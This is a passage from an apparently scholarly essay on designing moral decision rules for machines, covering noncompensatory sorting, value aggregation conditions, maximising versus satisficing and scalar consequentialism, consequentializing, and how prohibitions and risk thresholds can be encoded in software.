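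The first axiom, *linearity*, applies to any two values on one criterion, such as 8 and 3 for honesty. If changing the 3 to an 8 makes some forbidden option permissible, then changing an 8 to a 3 must never make any other forbidden option permissible. Linearity guarantees that the verdicts imply a consistent order of the values on each criterion.

The second axiom, *2-gradedness*, limits how much detail the verdicts may use. Together with linearity, it implies that each criterion distinguishes at most two levels. The rule that requires a sum of 18 breaks this axiom, as five options show:

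| Values | Sum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 6, 6) | 20 | Permissible |
| (6, 6, 6) | 18 | Permissible |
| (4, 6, 6) | 16 | Impermissible |
| (8, 5, 5) | 18 | Permissible |
| (6, 5, 5) | 16 | Impermissible |

When the other two scores are both 6, an option passes with a 6 for harm avoided but not with a 4. If they are both 5, a 6 is too low but an 8 passes. The rule therefore treats 4, 6 and 8 as three different levels. Bouyssou and Marchant prove that a two-class sorting fits the noncompensatory model exactly when it satisfies both axioms.

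Replacing the second axiom with a weaker one that permits a third level allows for vetoes. This lowest level must disqualify any option with a value in it, however good the option's other values are. In the rule with the veto, the three levels are 5 and above, 3 to 4, and below 3.

Bouyssou and Marchant suggest that psychologists could use such conditions to test whether a noncompensatory model explains a person's sorting. Designers could run the same test with the five options above. If the people whose judgement the machine is meant to follow give the verdicts in the table, no noncompensatory rule without a veto can reproduce their judgement.

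The name "noncompensatory" is slightly too strong, because good values can still make up for a bad one. D falls short on harm avoided but passes because its honesty and benefit are satisfactory. The model does exclude compensation by degree. Once honesty and benefit have reached 5, raising them further can't change the verdict on any option.

### Any orderly sorting can be written as a number

It is tempting to conclude that additive rules use numbers and noncompensatory rules replace them with principles. A theorem that Bouyssou and Marchant credit to Goldstein and to Greco and colleagues shows that this is wrong. If a sorting into two classes satisfies linearity, there are value functions uᵢ and a function F, increasing in each of its inputs, such that

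x is permissible if and only if F(u₁(x₁), …, uₙ(xₙ)) > 0.

The converse also holds. The only other requirement is a technical condition on infinitely fine scales, which is always met when each criterion has finitely many values.

The four sorting rules illustrate the theorem. Each rule permits the options whose number in that rule's row is zero or more. Adding one half to every number changes this condition to "above zero". The median is the middle of the three values.

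| Rule | Number | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum at least 18 | sum − 18 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Every value at least 5 | minimum − 5 | −3 | 1 | −4 | −1 |
| Two values at least 5 | median − 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The same, with a veto below 3 | the smaller of median − 5 and minimum − 3 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The proof of the theorem numbers the levels of each criterion in the order that the verdicts imply, then adds up these numbers for each option. If the total is T, F equals e^T for a permissible option and −e^(−T) for an impermissible one. The construction starts from the verdicts, so the values of F can't contain any moral information that the verdicts lack. Many other functions would work equally well, and the size of F doesn't measure how good an option is.

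Linearity is a mild condition, but it can fail. Bouyssou and Marchant give the example of a person who finds red sports cars and dark luxury cars attractive, but dark sports cars and red luxury cars ugly, so neither colour is better in general. In the clinic, sending more detail may be permissible for a patient who has asked for it and impermissible for one who has asked not to know. The designers can fix this by replacing "amount of detail" with "respect for the patient's wishes about information", which can be ordered from worse to better. Bouyssou and Marchant show that even without this change, a numerical function can represent the sorting, although it no longer increases with each criterion.

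The theorem doesn't imply that F is a sum. Belahcène, Mousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Criteria Sorting models and methods. Part II*, note that additive functions can't represent every orderly sorting. Suppose the clinic may pass on a patient's data if she has consented and understood what she consented to, or if somebody is in grave danger and there is no other way to help. No other pair of these four conditions is enough. In an additive score with cut-off λ, the two sufficient pairs would each score at least λ, so together they would score at least 2λ. Consent with danger, and understanding with the lack of another way, are both insufficient pairs, so together they would score less than 2λ. But both totals add up the same four contributions and must be equal, so no additive score exists. A combination of minimum and maximum can represent the rule.

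The dispute between additive and noncompensatory methods is therefore about which trade-offs to permit. A reviewer can see a rule's trade-offs by listing its minimally acceptable options, those that would fail if any value dropped by one step. Every permissible option is at least as good on all criteria as one of these. Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot prove that ELECTRE TRI can represent any orderly sorting if designers may use as many profiles as they like, and such a list can supply the profiles. With whole-number values, the rule with the veto has three minimally acceptable options, (5, 5, 3), (5, 3, 5) and (3, 5, 5). The rule that requires a sum of 18 has 82, including (10, 0, 8), an option with no honesty at all. A reviewer can discuss three borderline cases one by one but is unlikely to do so with 82.

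The theorem extends to more than two ordered classes, such as impermissible, permissible and praiseworthy. *An axiomatic approach to noncompensatory sorting methods in MCDM, II* (Bouyssou and Marchant, 2005) shows that a single function with several cut-offs is enough to separate the classes.

### Four conditions on value aggregation

Even if almost any sorting can be written as a number, general principles might still narrow down how to compute it. Baum and Slavkovik propose four conditions for a function that combines a list of moral values into one value on the same scale. They regard each condition as minimal and widely accepted, at least among people who think such values should be combined at all.

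- *Idempotence*: a list with a single value gets that value.
- *Neutrality*: adding a morally neutral value to the list changes nothing.
- *Positive responsiveness*: adding a morally positive value makes the result strictly higher.
- *Pareto*: raising one value in the list never lowers the result.

Several familiar methods fail. Let 0 be neutral, start with the values 6 and 4, and add either a 0 or a 2.

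| Method | 6, 4 | 6, 4, 0 | 6, 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Minimum | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Maximum | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 3.3 | 4 |

The minimum, the maximum and the average all fail positive responsiveness, because the extra 2 doesn't raise the result. The minimum and the average also fail neutrality. The maximum fails it too if values can be negative, since adding a 0 to a list containing only −3 raises the maximum to 0. All three satisfy idempotence and Pareto. The sum satisfies all four conditions, as long as the scale has no upper or lower limit.

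The failure of the average is a fault in a machine that lists whatever considerations it finds, because adding a small benefit to the list would make an option look worse. The minimum is easier to defend, because a designer who uses it wants to know whether an option is seriously bad in any respect, and extra benefits don't affect the answer. That designer has grounds to reject positive responsiveness.

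Three of the four conditions concern single values or lists that grow longer, so only Pareto constrains the comparison when every option has values on the same three criteria, as in the clinic. The sum, the minimum and the product all satisfy Pareto. Even for lists of varying length, the product meets all four conditions if every value is positive and 1 is the neutral value. The conditions therefore don't determine whether A, which has the highest sum, ranks above D, which has the highest product.

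Positive responsiveness doesn't exclude vetoes. It requires a vetoed option's score to rise with each additional benefit, but the rises can become smaller and smaller. For example, if each benefit halves the score's distance from zero, the score goes from −8 to −4 to −2 and keeps improving, but never reaches a cut-off of zero.

A more serious problem is that two of the conditions, idempotence and positive responsiveness, contradict each other on a scale with a highest value. Baum and Slavkovik mention two such ranges, from 0 to 1 and from −1 to 1, as possible scales of moral value. Suppose an option has a single value, 1, which is morally positive. Idempotence requires its result to be 1. If we add a second positive value, positive responsiveness requires a result above 1, which neither scale allows.

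The designers can avoid this problem in several ways. One is to exclude the top value. If values run from 0, which is neutral, up to but not including 1, the designers can multiply the values' distances from 1 and subtract the product from 1. Two values of 0.5 then give 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, a third gives 0.875, and all four conditions hold. However, no single consideration can ever count as perfect. Another way is to let the result exceed the scale of its inputs, as an ordinary sum does, but then a cut-off chosen for single values may no longer suit the combined ones.

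A third way to combine values on the scale from 0 to 1 is to add them and cap the total at 1, which gives up strict responsiveness once the total reaches 1. A machine that picks the highest score then can't distinguish an option that has just reached 1 from one with many further merits. The cap makes no difference to a machine that only checks whether scores meet a cut-off of 1 or less, because both options pass either way.

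## Does being permissible follow from being good enough?

A machine can take the option with the highest moral score or accept any option that scores high enough. Moral philosophers have long disputed which is right, mostly within *consequentialism*, the family of theories that judge an act by how good its outcome is. Utilitarianism, the best-known of them, measures this by the well-being the outcome contains. Consequentialists can agree completely about which outcomes are better and still disagree about which acts are wrong.

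*The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism* (Norcross, 2006) uses Joel Feinberg's example of a doctor who hears of an epidemic in a remote village. Suppose the doctor can do nothing, send medicine with little sacrifice (easy help), or risk his life by going to the village to treat people (great sacrifice), and that these options have moral values of 0, 4 and 10.

| View | Implication for the doctor |
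|---|---|
| Maximising | He must make the great sacrifice, and both other options are wrong |
| Satisficing, with a cut-off of 4 | He may send medicine or go, but may not walk away |
| Scalar | Going is best and walking away is worst, but no option is right or wrong |

On the maximising view, an act is right when none of the agent's other options would do more good, and wrong otherwise. Norcross says this has been the dominant view among consequentialists since at least Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century. Its critics object that it is too demanding. Norcross points out that people can't swap morality for something easier, the way someone who finds mountain climbing too demanding can switch to reading about it. The critics must therefore mean that morality doesn't require the doctor to go. A utilitarian can reply that it does, and that common sense has been wrong before, for instance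 about the moral status of women.

### Permission to make things worse

Michael Slote's *Common-Sense Morality and Consequentialism* (1985) is the usual source for satisficing consequentialism. Simon's house seller used a threshold to decide when an offer was acceptable to him, but in this theory the threshold determines when an act is right. The doctor can therefore do his duty without doing the best he can.

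In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) formulates several versions of the view and argues that they all permit people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. For example, suppose a pump is about to drain a flooded mine in time to save twelve miners. An engineer could switch it off early, so that only ten survive and nobody benefits. This would be permissible whether "good enough" means saving at least ten miners, saving at most two fewer than the best option would, or achieving at least 80% of the best outcome.

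The case for relaxing the maximising rule was that saving more people can demand too great a sacrifice from the agent, not that ten survivors are enough. The engineer sacrifices nothing by leaving the pump running. Some satisficers therefore allow a worse outcome only when the better one requires a personal sacrifice, but Bradley argues that these versions of satisficing fail too.

Chappell (2017) also holds that a theory should allow worse outcomes only for a good reason. His version of satisficing sets an "effort ceiling", which Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, describes as a limit on how much willpower a situation requires. People must do at least as much good as they could with that much effort. The engineer must leave the pump alone because doing so takes no willpower.

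Effort is a worse excuse in other cases. If a man is so angry that holding back from killing would take more willpower than the ceiling requires, the rule permits him to kill, unless the ceiling is higher for such cases. Slater argues in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* that the verdicts of effort satisficing should still concern us. A designer would also have to adapt the idea, since a machine has no willpower. The limit would more likely be on money spent or risk to the user.

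### Only better and worse

Norcross rejects the distinction between right and wrong. He holds that an act can be better or worse than its alternatives, by a larger or smaller amount, but that there is no further moral fact about whether it is right.

His main argument starts from a supposed duty to give 10% of one's income to charity. Smith is torn between giving 9% and 10%, and Jones between 11% and 12%. The extra percentage point is worth $5,000 in both cases. A utilitarian should put as much effort into persuading Jones to give the larger amount as into persuading Smith, because $5,000 does the same good from either of them. Yet under the supposed duty, only Smith would act wrongly by giving the smaller amount.

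If the line matters in itself, it should sometimes outweigh a difference in the amount of good done. Norcross therefore moves the line to $10,000 and makes the amounts slightly unequal. Smith is wavering between giving $10,000 and $9,000, and Jones between $9,000 and $7,999. Persuading Smith to give the larger amount raises an extra $1,000 and brings him up to the line, while persuading Jones to do so raises an extra $1,001 but leaves him below it. Norcross says that no utilitarian would think it more important to persuade Smith.

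This is a reason for designers not to make a permissibility class into a target. A fundraising assistant that maximises the number of donors who reach $10,000 would persuade Smith rather than Jones, even if Jones were wavering between giving $9,000 and nothing. It would raise an extra $1,000 when it could have raised an extra $9,000.

Norcross also argues that any line is arbitrary, including the maximiser's line between the best option and the second best. We treat winning a race as special, but we also give medals to the top three, and he regards both as conventions. *Degrees and Demands*, a discussion of his later book, describes it as clearly arbitrary to call the second-best action wrong when it is only slightly worse than the best.

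A cut-off can have a clear meaning without marking a large moral difference. Norcross suggests that a utilitarian can compare each being's experience with having no experience at all, add up the differences, and call the outcome good if the total is positive. This gives a meaningful zero, much as Bana e Costa's neutral standard does. But Norcross denies that crossing zero is especially important. In his example, one god is choosing between a world worth +1 and a world worth −1, and another between a world worth +1 and a world worth +1 billion. If you could advise only one of them, you should advise the second, whose choice makes a much larger difference.

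Lawlor (2009), in *The rejection of scalar consequentialism*, replies that absolutes such as right and wrong can be derived without difficulty from a property that comes in degrees. He also argues that Norcross can't justify the claim that every threshold is arbitrary, and that the argument about donors shows only that consequentialists don't care about permissibility. This last reply seems right, because the argument is about which changes are most worth bringing about, and a duty can have a sharp boundary even when its effects do not. A tenant who pays $999 of a $1,000 rent has paid almost as much as one who pays in full, but only the first still owes something. However, a contract sets the tenant's boundary, and a satisficer still has to explain what sets the doctor's.

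### Blame and obligation without a line

Norcross argues that utilitarians should not define a wrong act as one that deserves blame. The definition might appeal to them because people blame wrongdoers, and because blame comes in degrees, it could give a scalar account of wrongness. He objects that utilitarians must judge blaming by its consequences, like any other act. He imagines Agnes, who has always done as much good as she could. Punishing her as a scapegoat might still do more good than leaving her alone, but it would be absurd to conclude that she has done something wrong.

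Norcross concludes that utilitarians can't accept any conceptual link between wrongness and blame. He openly accepts the unwelcome implication that if punishing Agnes would do slightly more good than not punishing her, a utilitarian will judge punishing her to be better, and her innocence doesn't count against it even as a weak presumption.

A scalar theory also contains no obligations, which raises the question of how it can guide anyone. Norcross answers that reasons can guide action without commanding it. For example, his judgement that cauliflower is better for him than pizza guides him more or less strongly depending on how much better he thinks it is. Lawlor accepts that a scalar theory can guide action to some extent, but denies that we could abolish "ought" without serious loss.

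Norcross's answer works for choosing an action, since a machine can take the best option. It is less useful to anyone who needs a yes-or-no verdict. A person reviewing the email assistant's conduct could learn that its reply scored two points below the best one available, but not whether its user owed the host an apology for it.

Norcross allows that the notions of right and wrong could be useful in practice. Societies that believe in a clear line between the two may be happier than others, and people can compare different ways of drawing the line by their results. He thinks only extensive empirical research could settle whether we should keep these notions. *Morality by degrees* (Norcross, 2020) adds a contextualist account of words such as "right" and "permissible", on which sentences containing them can be true or false even though the underlying theory makes no demands.

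Designers could choose a machine's cut-off on the same basis, by looking at what happens when the machine uses it. Such a cut-off is a policy, and an act just below it is not much worse than one that just reaches it.

Chappell argues in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good* that the core insights of the maximising, satisficing and scalar views don't conflict. This is plausible if each view answers a separate question: which act is best, which acts are at least decent, and how much better one act is than another. A machine could use the same scores to recommend the highest-scoring act and to refuse acts that score below a cut-off.

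Neither alternative clearly avoids the original complaint about demandingness. Case argues in *Rethinking Demandingness* that satisficing and scalar consequentialism are no less demanding than maximising consequentialism. The scalar view certainly leaves the moral reasons as strong as they were, since the doctor who stays at home still does ten points less good than he could.

### Going beyond duty

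Most people think that the doctor does something admirable if he goes to the village and nothing wrong if he only sends medicine. An act is *supererogatory* if it goes beyond duty, meaning that it is morally better than another permissible option. On the maximising view, no act is supererogatory, because anything short of the best is wrong. On the scalar view, there are no duties to go beyond, but Norcross explains the intuition by saying that we are thinking of acts considerably better than we would expect from a reasonably decent person.

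Satisficing leaves room for supererogation, but a fixed cut-off gives the wrong result when the available options change. Suppose no courier can reach the village, so the doctor can only go himself or walk away. Walking away now seems permissible. But it still has a moral value of 0, below the cut-off of 4, so the rule requires him to risk his life.

The philosopher Douglas Portmore has a different explanation of what the doctor may do. In *Consequentialism and Moral Rationalism*, he defends what he calls *moral rationalism*, the view that morality can require only what a person has decisive reason to do when all reasons count, including self-interested ones. In *Précis*, he says he gave up utilitarianism because he couldn't reconcile it with moral rationalism, partly because utilitarianism requires unreasonable sacrifices. The doctor's interest in staying alive is not a moral reason to stay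 at home, but on Portmore's account it can prevent the moral reason for going from becoming a duty.

In *Dual-Ranking Act-Consequentialism*, Portmore therefore ranks options twice, once by moral reasons alone and once by all reasons together. An option is impermissible if some alternative is better on both rankings. The next table gives each of the doctor's options an overall value as well as a moral one.

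| Option | Moral value | Overall value | All three options available | Easy help unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk away | 0 | 0 | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Easy help | 4 | 3 | Permissible | – |
| Great sacrifice | 10 | −2 | Permissible | Permissible |

Easy help ranks above walking away both morally and overall, so the doctor may not walk away while he can send medicine. The sacrifice is morally better than easy help but worse overall, so neither rules out the other. Without easy help, no option beats walking away on both rankings, so walking away becomes permissible.

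A machine that permits only the highest-scoring options cannot reach these verdicts if each option's score is fixed. When all three options are available, the sacrifice is permissible and walking away is not, so the sacrifice must score higher. When only those two are available, both are permissible, so their scores must be equal. Permitting every option that reaches a fixed cut-off fails too, because walking away would have to score below the cut-off when all three options are available and reach it when only those two are.

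A tolerance rule, which permits any option that scores within a fixed distance of the best, can match the verdicts. If walking away scores 0, easy help 4 and the sacrifice 2, and the tolerance is 3, then the cut-off is 1 and only walking away fails. Without easy help, the best score is 2, the cut-off falls to −1, and both remaining options pass.

But these scores rank the sacrifice below easy help, although the sacrifice is morally better. Changing the scores won't fix this. If the sacrifice scored at least as high as easy help, removing easy help would leave the best score and the cut-off unchanged, so walking away would still fall below the cut-off. No rule that calculates its cut-off from the best score alone can both identify what is permissible here and score the sacrifice above easy help.

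Using the overall values as the scores doesn't work either, since a tolerance wide enough to permit the sacrifice, which scores −2, would also permit walking away, which scores 0.

Dual ranking always permits the morally best option, because no other option can be morally better. This means it always permits at least one option, but also that it permits the best one however great the sacrifice. That may be acceptable when the doctor risks his own life. It is more worrying when a machine spends its user's savings on a small moral gain, so designers who adopt the rule should limit what the machine may sacrifice on someone else's behalf.

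Portmore defends the structure against the charges that it is ad hoc, that it forbids some self-sacrifices that don't make things worse for others, and that it violates standard axioms of expected utility theory. The doctor's case shows how a violation of one of those axioms, transitivity, can arise. If two options were equally good whenever both were permissible, walking away would be as good as the sacrifice, and the sacrifice would be as good as easy help, yet easy help is better than walking away. A defender can reply that two options may both be permissible without being equally good.

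### The price of the agent's interests

Dual ranking still requires choosing a number. The overall values in the example could come from subtracting the burden on the doctor from the moral values, with a burden of 1 for sending medicine and 12 for going. The next table shows the results of multiplying these burdens by different weights before subtracting them.

| Weight on own cost | Overall value of easy help | Overall value of sacrifice | Permissible with all three options | Permissible without easy help |
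|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | Sacrifice | Sacrifice |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 | Easy help, sacrifice | Sacrifice |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | Easy help, sacrifice | Walk away, sacrifice |
| 5 | −1 | −50 | All three | Walk away, sacrifice |

At a weight of 0.5 the doctor must go in either case, as the maximising view requires, but at a weight of 5 he need not even send medicine.

The same choice arises in explicit versions of the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes two of them. Theodore Sider's *self/other utilitarianism* uses one ranking that counts everyone's well-being and another that leaves out the agent's. If you have one aspirin and a severe headache, and a stranger has a mild one, taking the aspirin yourself is better in total and giving it away is better for others, so you may do either.

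However, self/other utilitarianism never lets you favour yourself when doing so lowers total well-being. Suppose you need two painkillers to relieve your moderate pain, while each of two strangers in similar pain needs only one. Giving the tablets away is better both in total and for others, so you may not keep them. *Schefflerian utilitarianism* can permit keeping them because it counts the agent's well-being ten times in one of the rankings. If relieving one person's pain is worth 1, keeping the tablets scores 10 on that ranking and giving them away scores 2. Giving them away is still better for others, so both options are permissible.

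The encyclopedia acknowledges that the multiplier of ten seems arbitrary. With that multiplier, helping becomes a duty when others would gain more than ten times what the agent would lose. Schefflerian utilitarianism therefore has a threshold too, but it applies to the ratio of others' gain to the agent's loss, not to the total amount of good. The theory also answers the mine objection, because the engineer loses nothing by leaving the pump on and so has no excuse for switching it off.

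### Rewriting a theory as maximising

A designer whose software works by maximising a score might hope to rewrite any moral theory in that form. Philosophers call this *consequentializing*. *Consequentializing moral theories* (Portmore, 2007) proposes taking whatever considerations a theory uses to decide what is right and building them into the ranking of outcomes. If the theory forbids breaking promises, the new ranking lowers outcomes in which the agent breaks a promise.

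The rewritten theory should give the same verdicts for a different reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lying is wrong on a religious theory because God wills us to follow the Ten Commandments. On the theory's consequentialist counterpart, lying is wrong because an outcome in which the agent lies ranks below one in which he breaks no commandment.

Some philosophers consequentialize for practical reasons. The encyclopedia quotes Seth Lazar, who rewrites his own non-consequentialist theory so that he can apply decision theory to it when information is incomplete. The rewriting is useful to him only if it preserves the original verdicts.

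If a menu has at least one permissible option, we can easily reproduce a theory's verdicts on that menu by ranking every permissible outcome at the top and every impermissible one below. Finding one ranking that works for every menu is harder. Portmore claims that any plausible theory can be consequentialized, but Brown (2011) argues in *Consequentialize This* that several familiar kinds of theory cannot be.

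Brown chooses a definition meant to make the consequentializer's task as easy as possible. A theory counts as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of outcomes such that, in every menu, the permissible options are those whose outcomes rank at least as high as all the others. A ranking is complete if it can compare any two outcomes. Brown proves that a theory fits this definition exactly when it satisfies three conditions.

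- *Agent neutrality*: the same options are permissible for everyone who faces the same menu.
- *No moral dilemmas*: every menu contains at least one permissible option.
- *Dominance*: if x is permissible and y is impermissible in one menu, then y is impermissible in every menu that contains x.

The harder half of the proof starts with the three conditions and builds a ranking. In this ranking, y counts as at least as good as x if y is permissible when x and y are the only options. Since one of the two must be permissible, the ranking is complete. The remaining step is to prove that the ranking is transitive.

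Suppose "at least as good as" is not transitive. Then there are options x, y and z such that y is at least as good as x, and z is at least as good as y, but z is not at least as good as x. Only x is permissible in a choice between x and z, so Dominance makes z impermissible when all three are available. If y were permissible in that larger menu, Dominance would make z impermissible in a choice between y and z, but we assumed that z is permissible there. So y is also impermissible in the larger menu. So is x, because if x were permissible, Dominance would make y impermissible in a choice between x and y, and we assumed that y is permissible there. No option in the larger menu is permissible, which contradicts the second condition.

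Portmore's verdicts on the doctor violate Dominance. When the doctor can make the sacrifice, give easy help, or walk away, the sacrifice is permissible and walking away is not, but when easy help is unavailable, both are permissible. Brown notes that Schefflerian utilitarianism similarly violates Dominance.

Brown's example is a satisficing theory that permits any outcome with at least 80% of the best available well-being. If the outcomes are worth 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so the 100 passes and the 80 fails. Replacing the 120 with a 60 lowers the cut-off to 80, and the 80 now passes even though the 100 is still available.

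Brown's result doesn't apply to every form of satisficing. A rule that permits every option above a fixed cut-off, or the best option if none is above it, satisfies all three conditions. As the discussion of empty permissible sets showed, this rule is equivalent to maximising the score with everything above the cut-off treated as equal.

Other theories violate agent neutrality. Many people believe that you must not kill one person even to stop someone else from killing two. On this view, if you and I each have to choose between an outcome in which only you violate a right and one in which only I do, I should choose the first and you should choose the second, so our choices can't both follow from a single ranking of the outcomes.

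If several machines share one table of outcome values, and the table only counts lies, each machine will tell a lie to prevent two lies by others. The designers could avoid this by giving each machine its own ranking, in which its own lies count for more. Brown argues that there would then be no single good that everyone ought to maximise. That matters for the definition of consequentialism, but it wouldn't stop the machines from working.

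A theory with absolute prohibitions that can conflict violates the condition against dilemmas. Defenders of consequentializing can answer that theories with dilemmas are implausible, and according to the encyclopedia, the philosopher James Dreier does so. The same answer is less convincing in the doctor's case, because the verdicts that violate Dominance there are common sense.

A better defence is to allow incomplete rankings. On this approach, one option outranks another only if it is better both morally and overall, and every option that no other outranks is permissible. This gives all of Portmore's verdicts on the doctor. Such dual-ranking theories count as consequentialist under the encyclopedia's definition, which requires only that no alternative outrank a permissible option.

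Brown objects that the verdicts would then be compatible with more than one ranking. Two different outcomes worth (4, 3) could be equally good or impossible to compare, and either way the same options would be permissible in every menu. He concludes that this is not an attractive way to define consequentialism. Whichever definition is used, the designers can't assign one fixed number to each of the doctor's options and rely on an ordinary maximiser to produce the right permissible sets.

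Designers could let the scores depend on the menu, giving 1 to each option that is permissible in that menu and 0 to the rest. But they would have to work out which options are permissible before they could calculate the scores. It is simpler to store both of Portmore's values for each option and have the machine check whether any alternative beats it on both.

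## Is a prohibition more than a very large penalty?

Consequentializing suggests an easy way to build a prohibition into a machine that maximises a score, which is to lower the score of every option that breaks it. Suppose the designers want the machine never to perform acts of some type K, such as lying. They have three main ways to encode this:

- *Finite penalty*: subtract a fixed number of points for each act of type K, then take the highest score.
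- *Lexical priority*: prefer options with fewer acts of type K, and compare scores only when options tie.
- *Filter*: remove every option that includes an act of type K, then take the highest score among the rest.

For the party invitation, all three can produce the same reply. Each reply gets between 0 and 20 points, because honesty and the host's feelings count for up to 10 each. A penalty of 25 lowers the score for inventing an illness from 12 to −13, so the assistant declines without giving a reason. Different marks wouldn't make it lie, since a lie can score at most −5 and a truthful reply scores at least 0. In general, if the scores before the penalty can never differ by more than B, a penalty above B works like a filter on every menu that has at least one option free of K.

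The penalty can fail to rule out a lie when benefits have no upper limit. Suppose the assistant declines several parties in one message, scores each host's feelings separately and adds the scores. With n hosts, the lie about being ill scores 2 + 10n − 25, and declining without a reason scores 6 + 5n. Declining without a reason scores higher with five hosts, 31 to 27, but the lie scores higher with six, 37 to 36. If the penalty is raised to 1,000, the lie still scores higher once there are 201 hosts.

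Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves a general version of this result. A machine that maximises expected value can't uphold an absolute constraint if benefits add up without limit and each consideration contributes the same amount whatever else is true of the act. Designers who want a finite penalty to act as an absolute prohibition therefore have to cap the benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example in which saving lives adds at most 100 points in total and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000, so no number of lives can justify a killing that is certain. But when the total is near the cap, saving more lives adds almost nothing to the score.

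Even where the three encodings agree on ordinary menus, they differ on unusual ones.

| Situation | Finite penalty | Lexical priority | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lie brings an enormous benefit | Lies if the benefit exceeds the penalty | Tells the truth | Tells the truth |
| Every reply contains lies | Takes the highest score after penalties | Takes a reply with the fewest lies | Permits nothing and needs a fallback |
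| One lie now would prevent five later lies by the same machine | Lies, if it scores whole plans and little else is at stake | Lies, if it compares whole plans | Tells the truth, if it tests each act separately |

The last row matters for *deontological* theories, which hold that some kinds of act are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. Tarsney writes in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that such theories typically forbid a lie even when it is the only way to avoid telling five equally wrong lies later. A filter on each act fits this view without adjustment. The other two encodings fit it only if the designers count the present lie but not the future ones.

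### Errors near the line

Some prohibitions need a cutoff on a quality that comes in degrees. The email assistant's designers might have it rate how misleading each draft is, from 0 to 10, and remove drafts rated 5 or more. Suppose the ratings contain random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A draft whose true value is 3 then has about a 2% chance of being removed by mistake, while one at 4.9 has a 46% chance.

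With a penalty of two points per unit of misleadingness, overrating a draft's misleadingness by 0.2 lowers its score by 0.4 points anywhere on the scale. Under the filter, the same error makes no difference to a draft at 3 but removes a draft at 4.9. Small errors therefore matter more near the filter's cut-off, and designers should measure the accuracy of the ratings there in particular.

Searching many options makes these errors more dangerous. A draft whose true value is 6 has about a 16% chance of being wrongly accepted. If the assistant writes 20 such drafts and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one is accepted is about 97%. Lowering the cut-off to 3 reduces that probability to about 3%, but it also rejects half the drafts whose true value is 3, which are acceptable.

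### Any risk, certainty or a limit

A machine may also be unsure whether an act is of type K. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this as a problem for theories with absolute prohibitions. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended it to every theory that gives some considerations lexical priority over others. Let p be the probability, on the available evidence, that an act is of type K. Huemer considers three answers to the problem.

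If an act is forbidden whenever it has any chance of violating a prohibition, almost everything is forbidden. Any action might break a promise the agent has forgotten, and driving a friend to the airport might kill a pedestrian. If an act is forbidden only when it is certain to violate a prohibition, the prohibition almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is to set a limit t between 0 and 1, and to let good enough consequences justify an act only if its probability of violating the prohibition is below t.

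Huemer's example is the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong. A court that required certainty of guilt could never punish anyone, but a court system that requires less will almost certainly punish some innocent people, and those who set it up know this.

Designers might try to forbid only what the agent can know for certain, such as its own intentions. The doctrine of double effect, for instance, forbids intentionally harming the innocent but can permit harming them as a side effect. Huemer tests it on a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering. The pilot could say he didn't intend his victims to be innocent, since his plan would have worked just as well if they had all been soldiers. To condemn him, the doctrine must also forbid intentionally harming people he has good reason to believe are innocent, and then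 it must specify how probable their innocence has to be.

The software equivalent is to forbid a particular command, such as the one that deletes a file. A program can check with certainty whether a command is the forbidden one. But the designers usually care about an effect, such as the loss of data the user needs, and other commands may cause that too.

### The two skiers

A limit on risk also faces a problem when risks combine. In Jackson and Smith's case, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless you shoot that skier. Your moral theory requires you to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others but absolutely forbids killing people who pose a threat innocently. You don't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing.

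Suppose you may shoot a skier only if you are at least 95% certain he is guilty, and you are independently 96% certain of the guilt of each of two skiers. Each shot is permissible on its own. But the probability that both skiers are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216, so shooting both carries a 0.0784 risk of killing someone innocent, which is above the limit of 0.05. In general, two independent risks of p combine to 2p − p².

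The limit therefore seems to permit each shot and forbid the pair. This violates *agglomeration*, the principle that acts which are separately permissible are permissible together. The principle can fail when acts interfere with each other. Huemer imagines a bomb that you can defuse by cutting either of two wires but that explodes if you cut both. He therefore applies the principle only where each act is permissible whether or not the agent performs the other. The two shootings seem to meet this condition, since shooting one skier has no effect on the other's guilt or on the danger to the other group.

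You could avoid the contradiction by judging each shot on its own. But Jackson and Smith suppose that you can kill both skiers with one bullet. This single act has a 0.0784 risk, so the limit forbids it. It is hard to believe that you may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

Alternatively, you could apply the limit to your total risk, so that shooting one skier makes it impermissible to shoot the other. Huemer objects that this would shut down any large system of criminal justice. Suppose the total risk of punishing an innocent person must stay below 0.05, and courts convict only when the probability of innocence is a thousandth of that. After 1,026 convictions, the total risk exceeds the limit. If each juror has a separate allowance instead, the standard of proof in a trial depends on how many risky convictions the jurors have already taken part in.

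Designers would face the same choice with several copies of a program. If each copy has its own allowance, the owner can take more risk by running more copies. If all copies share one allowance, one copy can be forbidden from doing something because another copy has already taken the same risk.

Lexical priority for a goal produces the reverse problem. In Huemer's example, you have $20,000 to give away, and you think that helping produce a masterpiece outweighs any amount of ordinary poverty relief, provided the masterpiece is likely enough. Two artists need $10,000 each. If the required probability is 0.05 and each artist has a 0.04 chance, supporting both is right even though each gift is a mistake when judged separately.

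### Constraints owed to one person at a time

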